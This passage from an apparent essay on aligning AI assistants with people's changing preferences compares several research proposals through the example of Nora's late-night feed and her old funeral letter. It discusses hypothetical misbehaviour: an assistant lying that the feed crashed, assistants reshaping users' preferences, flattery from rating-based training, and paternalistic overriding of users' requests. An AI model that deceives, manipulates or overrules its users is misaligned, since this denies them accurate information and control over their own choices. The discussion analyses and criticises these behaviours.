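The scheme is based on what a person prefers around a particular time, so what Nora wanted at 25 counts only if she still cares about honouring it at 60. It therefore sets the letter aside. It would also set the letter aside if she had lost the wish through dementia rather than by changing her mind, though many people would then want the letter to count for more.

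### Asking people to reflect

Yudkowsky and Armstrong both leave the system to predict what people would think. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had people do some of the thinking themselves, in response to questions from a language model.

A user of their program starts with a value, such as respect, and comments on a few varied examples of how a simulated agent behaves. The language model lists features of the behaviour that she may be responding to and suggests others she might consider. She says which of them matter and why, and can revise her earlier comments. The program then gives her the example with the most uncertain label to judge. Uncertainty is 1 minus the gap between the probabilities it assigns to the two possible answers, so a 50% to 50% split between "respectful" and "disrespectful" gives 1, and a 90% to 10% split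 gives 0.2. Finally, a language model uses the whole conversation to judge new examples on the user's behalf, serving as a reward model for one person.

The researchers tested this in two studies at the University of Waterloo in Canada. In one, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples on a small grid was respectful towards three others, each of which owned an orchard. In the other, nine people decided whether a driverless car should stay on course or swerve when either choice could harm someone. After the conversation, each participant labelled 50 scenes, and the researchers compared how well several methods predicted those labels.

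| Method | Examples from each person | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with guided reflection | 4 (respect) or 6 (cars) | 68% | 65% |
| Same method without reflection | 4 (respect) or 6 (cars) | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network for each person | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network for the whole group | 30 | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would score about 50%. The respect figures average the accuracy for the two possible labels, because one label was more common. Reflection helped in both studies, though the second gain is very uncertain because that study had only nine people (95% confidence interval: 4 to 27 points). The networks did better on the car dilemmas, where people agreed more and each had supplied 30 examples. They did badly on respect because people meant such different things by it. Participants used 12 features between them to judge respect, and only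 one pair used the same set.

A serious problem is that participants labelled the scenes after the conversation. Blair and colleagues report that several had changed their idea of respect in response to the program's suggestions, so the version with reflection may have predicted the labels better partly because it had helped to shape them. The researchers regard these changes as a benefit of reflection, and some probably were, since people noticed things they had overlooked. In a fairer test, the program would suggest randomly chosen features to each person. If people's definitions shifted towards the features it suggested to them, their approval would be poor evidence that it had understood them.

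This method would suit Nora well. The assistant could ask whether she objects to the feed or only to losing sleep, and learn that she is happy to watch on the night before a holiday. It could also ask about the letter and learn that she no longer wants a priest. Nora would make both decisions, but the assistant could influence them through its choice of questions. For example, it would be fair to ask whether her family might find a religious service comforting, but the question would also nudge her toward having one.

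### Looking back from the end

An assistant that talks to Nora every day will probably change what she wants, whether or not anyone intends it to. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think engineers should accept this and try to govern the changes. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who she is, and abstract values, all of which can shift as she uses the system. In their framework, the system tries, within certain limits, to improve her well-being as best it can estimate it.

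One of these limits is on dissatisfaction. A person is dissatisfied if, looking back, she would rather have had some readily available alternative, and the designers rule out any plan that would leave her more dissatisfied than a set tolerance. Suppose dissatisfaction runs from 0 to 10 and the tolerance is 2. If a month of midnight videos would leave Nora at 7, the assistant mustn't give her that month, however much she would enjoy each night.

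This limit alone would permit manipulation for the same reason that final reward does. If Nora came to love the feed, she would look back without dissatisfaction. Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit how far a system may move someone's preferences from what they would have been under a baseline, such as leaving the person alone.

Suppose Nora's tastes would have stayed the same if she had been left alone. Under the three-week plans for her evening entertainment, her rating of the outrage videos rises from −8 to 10 after the first week, so the weekly differences from the baseline are 0, 18 and 18, or 36 in total. Her rating of the quizzes rises from 2 to 9, which gives a total of 14. With a budget of 20, the designers would allow the quizzes and forbid the videos.

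The same budget would forbid training for the race that Nora dreads now and will love later, since its numbers match those of the videos. But the baseline could be something other than leaving her alone. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education it might be what a human tutor would do, so for the race it could be what a good coach would do. If a coach would have won her over just as quickly, the total is 0. This gives a sensible answer, but only because whoever chose the baseline had already decided that coaches are a good influence.

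Nora's present craving is harder to handle. If nobody intervenes, she will go on wanting the feed at midnight, so helping her lose the craving moves her away from the baseline and uses up the budget, even though she wants to lose it. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention doesn't work for addiction, where someone may have to step in to protect a person's agency. The designers could instead count only the changes she hasn't asked for, but they would then have to make sure the assistant hadn't talked her into asking.

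What happens to the letter depends on when Nora looks back. At 60, she would reject a religious funeral. But if the period ended with her frightened in a hospital ward, having just asked for a priest, that request would be decisive. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require her endorsement over a longer stretch, which would reduce the influence of a single bad night. They would also forbid a system from making the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate. They advise caution where reliable evidence is limited, which is a good reason for the assistant not to argue with Nora about prayer.

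The framework is still a sketch. It includes no way to measure dissatisfaction or preferences, and nobody has yet tested it on users. Its limits are called "meta-preferences", which is a little misleading because designers choose them, not the people whose preferences are at stake. But Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these are value judgements and that other choices are possible, so people at least know what to argue about.

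### Keeping the reasons

If Nora had explained in her letter why she wanted a priest, the assistant would have less to guess. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that a bare ranking doesn't record why someone prefers one thing to another. They want AI systems, and the institutions that use them, to represent people's values together with the reasons for them. For example, someone may value honesty because it makes trust possible, or look after her health so that she can be there for her children.

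Suppose the letter says that Nora wants a priest because his prayers will help her soul. When she mentions that she has stopped believing this, the assistant can tell that the wish has lost its basis and ask whether she has another reason to keep it. It doesn't have to weigh her younger self against her older one. Reasons also help with the feed. An assistant that has recorded only that she ranks sleep above videos will wrongly put sleep first on the night before a holiday. If it has recorded that she hates being tired at work, it can infer without asking that sleep matters less that night.

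Edelman and colleagues describe a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed for finding the values behind people's opinions. A language model interviewed Americans about difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people initially wanted it to tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they thought it should consider whether she could talk to trusted mentors and how the choice related to her own faith and conscience. Participants also judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a map. In a representative sample, 89% thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is good evidence that people would accept such a process, but weaker evidence that the values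 it picks out are wiser, since the interviews may have steered people towards answers that sounded thoughtful.

Designers also need a test of what counts as a value, so that they can exclude fads, slogans and addictions. Edelman and colleagues discuss one that admits only things that are part of living well, and excludes mere means, such as getting rich. The designers must then decide whether Rawls's grass-counter passes. If he passes just by saying that counting is part of living well for him, a contented addict could pass by saying the same about his drug. If saying so isn't enough, the designers will decide by their own idea of a good life, and may not realise that they have imposed it.

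Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which shapes how people express themselves without determining what they say. The comparison only partly fits, because a grammar doesn't rule out sentences for being about trivial things. A better reply is that people could inspect and challenge what the system had recorded about them. Edelman and colleagues warn that a system trying to infer someone's "true" values may project arbitrary interpretations onto her behaviour. If the assistant had recorded all of Nora's late-night viewing as addiction, she could tell it that some of the videos are just funny.

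### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should aim to meet the standards of a role. A secretary, for example, isn't expected to work out what her employer's ideal self would want. For a narrow system, the standards would be those of its task. For a general assistant, they would come from the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't claim to be certain what people want, helps them make hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and lets their values develop without manipulating them. Such an assistant may put someone's values ahead of an immediate request, and may refuse to harm others.

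Lawyers already have a standard for cases like Nora's letter. In general, a later will replaces an earlier one if the person who made it was of sound mind and not under undue pressure. A similar rule for funeral wishes would give the right answer for Nora without any theory about which of her selves should count. It would also protect someone with dementia from a relative who got her to sign something new.

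The feed has no such settled standard. Some people would expect a good assistant to refuse at midnight if Nora had asked it to refuse that afternoon. Others would expect it to remind her of the request and then show her the videos. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the people affected should negotiate and agree on the standards, and they don't expect everyone to want the same ones. They imagine many AI systems with different standards for different uses, so Nora might be able to choose a strict assistant while her neighbour chose an easygoing one.

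Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values may agree on bad standards. In a town where most people get jobs through family connections, residents might agree that a good assistant should help them do this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a partial answer, because they draw on Scanlon's view that principles should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. An applicant without connections could reasonably reject the town's standard. But people then need to judge which objections are reasonable, and they can't settle that just by counting who agrees.

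For now, companies mostly write the standards themselves. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic distinguishes users' immediate desires from their deeper goals and asks Claude to give weight to their long-term flourishing. It accepts that users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn to write it. It doesn't want Claude to keep people coming back through compulsion, but it also regards paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. In the 2025 version of its guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, OpenAI says that if a user's request seems to conflict with her broader goals, the assistant should briefly mention the concern and leave the final decision to her.

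Under OpenAI's guidance, the assistant would probably remind Nora what she said that afternoon and then open the feed. Anthropic's guidance gives it somewhat more reason to hold back, because she has said that she doesn't endorse the habit. But that guidance also warns against paternalism, which is a reason to open the feed. Neither company would want the assistant to arrange a religious funeral for her against her present wishes.

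Edelman and colleagues criticise written principles of this kind, including OpenAI's Model Spec, for not specifying how the principles fit together. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an assistant told to be helpful might supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas instead. Explaining the reasons for each principle, as Anthropic tries to do, should make such cases easier, but respect for autonomy and concern for long-term flourishing can still conflict. Training can also make an assistant behave in ways its makers didn't intend, as training on users' ratings may have done with GPT-4o. Publishing the principles at least lets outsiders notice when an assistant doesn't follow them.

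### A floor under everyone's preferences

Kazeev and Phan think all of this still gives people's preferences too much authority. They point out that many people want things that damage their own societies. In a recent survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. In Europe, 68% of people agree that bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. People may have good reason to behave like this where institutions are corrupt, but an AI system that learned to help them would make the corruption harder to end.

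Kazeev and Phan would therefore train AI systems to meet a fixed floor, whatever users prefer. A system should aim to be competent, but only in ways that are factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above this floor, it should adapt to different languages and customs, and to disagreements in which neither side is plainly mistaken, such as how much weight to give to family or personal independence. They describe the floor as what people aspire to when they think about the AI they would want to deal with.

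They regard late-night video watching as a momentary choice encouraged by products that profit from it, not as a sign that people want to lose sleep. They would judge an assistant by its results, not by whether the user approves of its answer. But the user's goal determines which results matter, and at midnight Nora has two goals, sleep and a good laugh. The assistant should discourage her from watching if sleep comes first and find her something funny if the laugh does, but the floor doesn't determine which comes first.

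Suppose that honest reminders would get Nora to bed on four nights out of ten, while telling her that the feed had crashed would work on nine. An assistant trained only on results would learn to lie. Kazeev and Phan call this kind of paternalism the mirror image of flattery, because it deceives people to improve results, while flattery deceives them to win approval. They therefore treat honesty as a limit on what the system may do, so it can't lie to Nora even to get her five extra nights of sleep.

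One objection is that the floor is a particular culture's values presented as objective. Kazeev and Phan concede that they are defending it from within a tradition, but answer that each part of the floor has a benchmark other than people's approval. Accuracy depends on the facts, for example, and honesty on whether a system's statements match its own estimates. This is a good answer for accuracy and honesty, but it is less convincing for lawfulness, because predictable laws can be cruel, and for competence, because someone has to choose the goal. They also justify the floor on two grounds, that it reflects people's aspirations and that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules are useful for almost any goal. If people reflected and decided that they preferred comforting lies, the first justification would fail and only the second would remain.

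The floor also leaves Nora to decide what to do about her letter. The assistant must not hide the letter or pretend that it is still in force, but no benchmark can determine whether her funeral should be religious. This is a strength of the proposal, because it protects her from deception whatever she prefers and leaves the choice of funeral to her, since nobody else is in a better position to make it.

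### The case for doing as she asks

Every proposal that goes beyond what people ask for risks overruling them. If the assistant refuses to open the feed because it has calculated what Nora would want on reflection, she can reasonably reply that it is her phone and her evening, and she may think so even if the calculation is correct. Someone who adamantly refuses to enter an experience machine doesn't want others to force him into it on the grounds that he would thank them later.

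AI systems make this objection more pressing because one design may serve millions of people. Suppose an assistant with a million users blocks the feed whenever it predicts that the user would approve on reflection, and 90% of these predictions are right. If it predicted approval once for every user, it would wrongly block the feed for 100,000 people, when asking each of them would have taken a few seconds. People can argue with a friend who oversteps, and he will usually learn from it, but users may not realise that an assistant has decided for them.

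The AI researcher Paul Christiano has given a related reason for building systems that serve people's short-term preferences. People generally already want to stay informed, to be able to correct a system and to keep control of their affairs. A system that served those preferences well would leave people free to change their minds. It wouldn't need a correct theory of what they would eventually want, and if it misunderstood them, they could correct it.

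This is a strong argument against overruling people, but it doesn't mean that an assistant should do whatever they ask without comment. Suppose Vasanti had asked an assistant how to avoid provoking her husband. It could have answered the question and told her about the women's organisation that later helped her with a loan and work. Whether to leave would still have been her decision. If it had given her only the advice she requested, it would have treated her belief that she had no alternative as true.

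The argument also applies to people's preferences about how an assistant should treat their later requests. On Sunday, Nora might tell the assistant not to open the feed after eleven on work nights, and not to let her change this rule until the next morning. If she asks for the feed on Tuesday at midnight, the assistant can refuse without guessing at her ideal self, because she chose the rule, knows about it and can cancel it the next morning. She should still be able to reach her sister in an emergency. If she never made such a rule, the assistant should at most give her a reminder.

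This does favour Sunday's Nora over Tuesday's to some extent, as critics may object, but Tuesday's Nora loses only a few hours and can make a different rule on Wednesday. The same device would be much more dangerous for a funeral. If Nora told the assistant to ignore anything she said about priests when she was dying, and it obeyed, it would send away a priest she had asked to see when she was frightened, and she might have no later chance to cancel the instruction.

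Nobody needs to take that risk while she is well. The assistant can show her the letter, remind her that she wrote it at 25, and ask what she wants now. It can also ask whom she would trust to decide if she changed her mind near the end.
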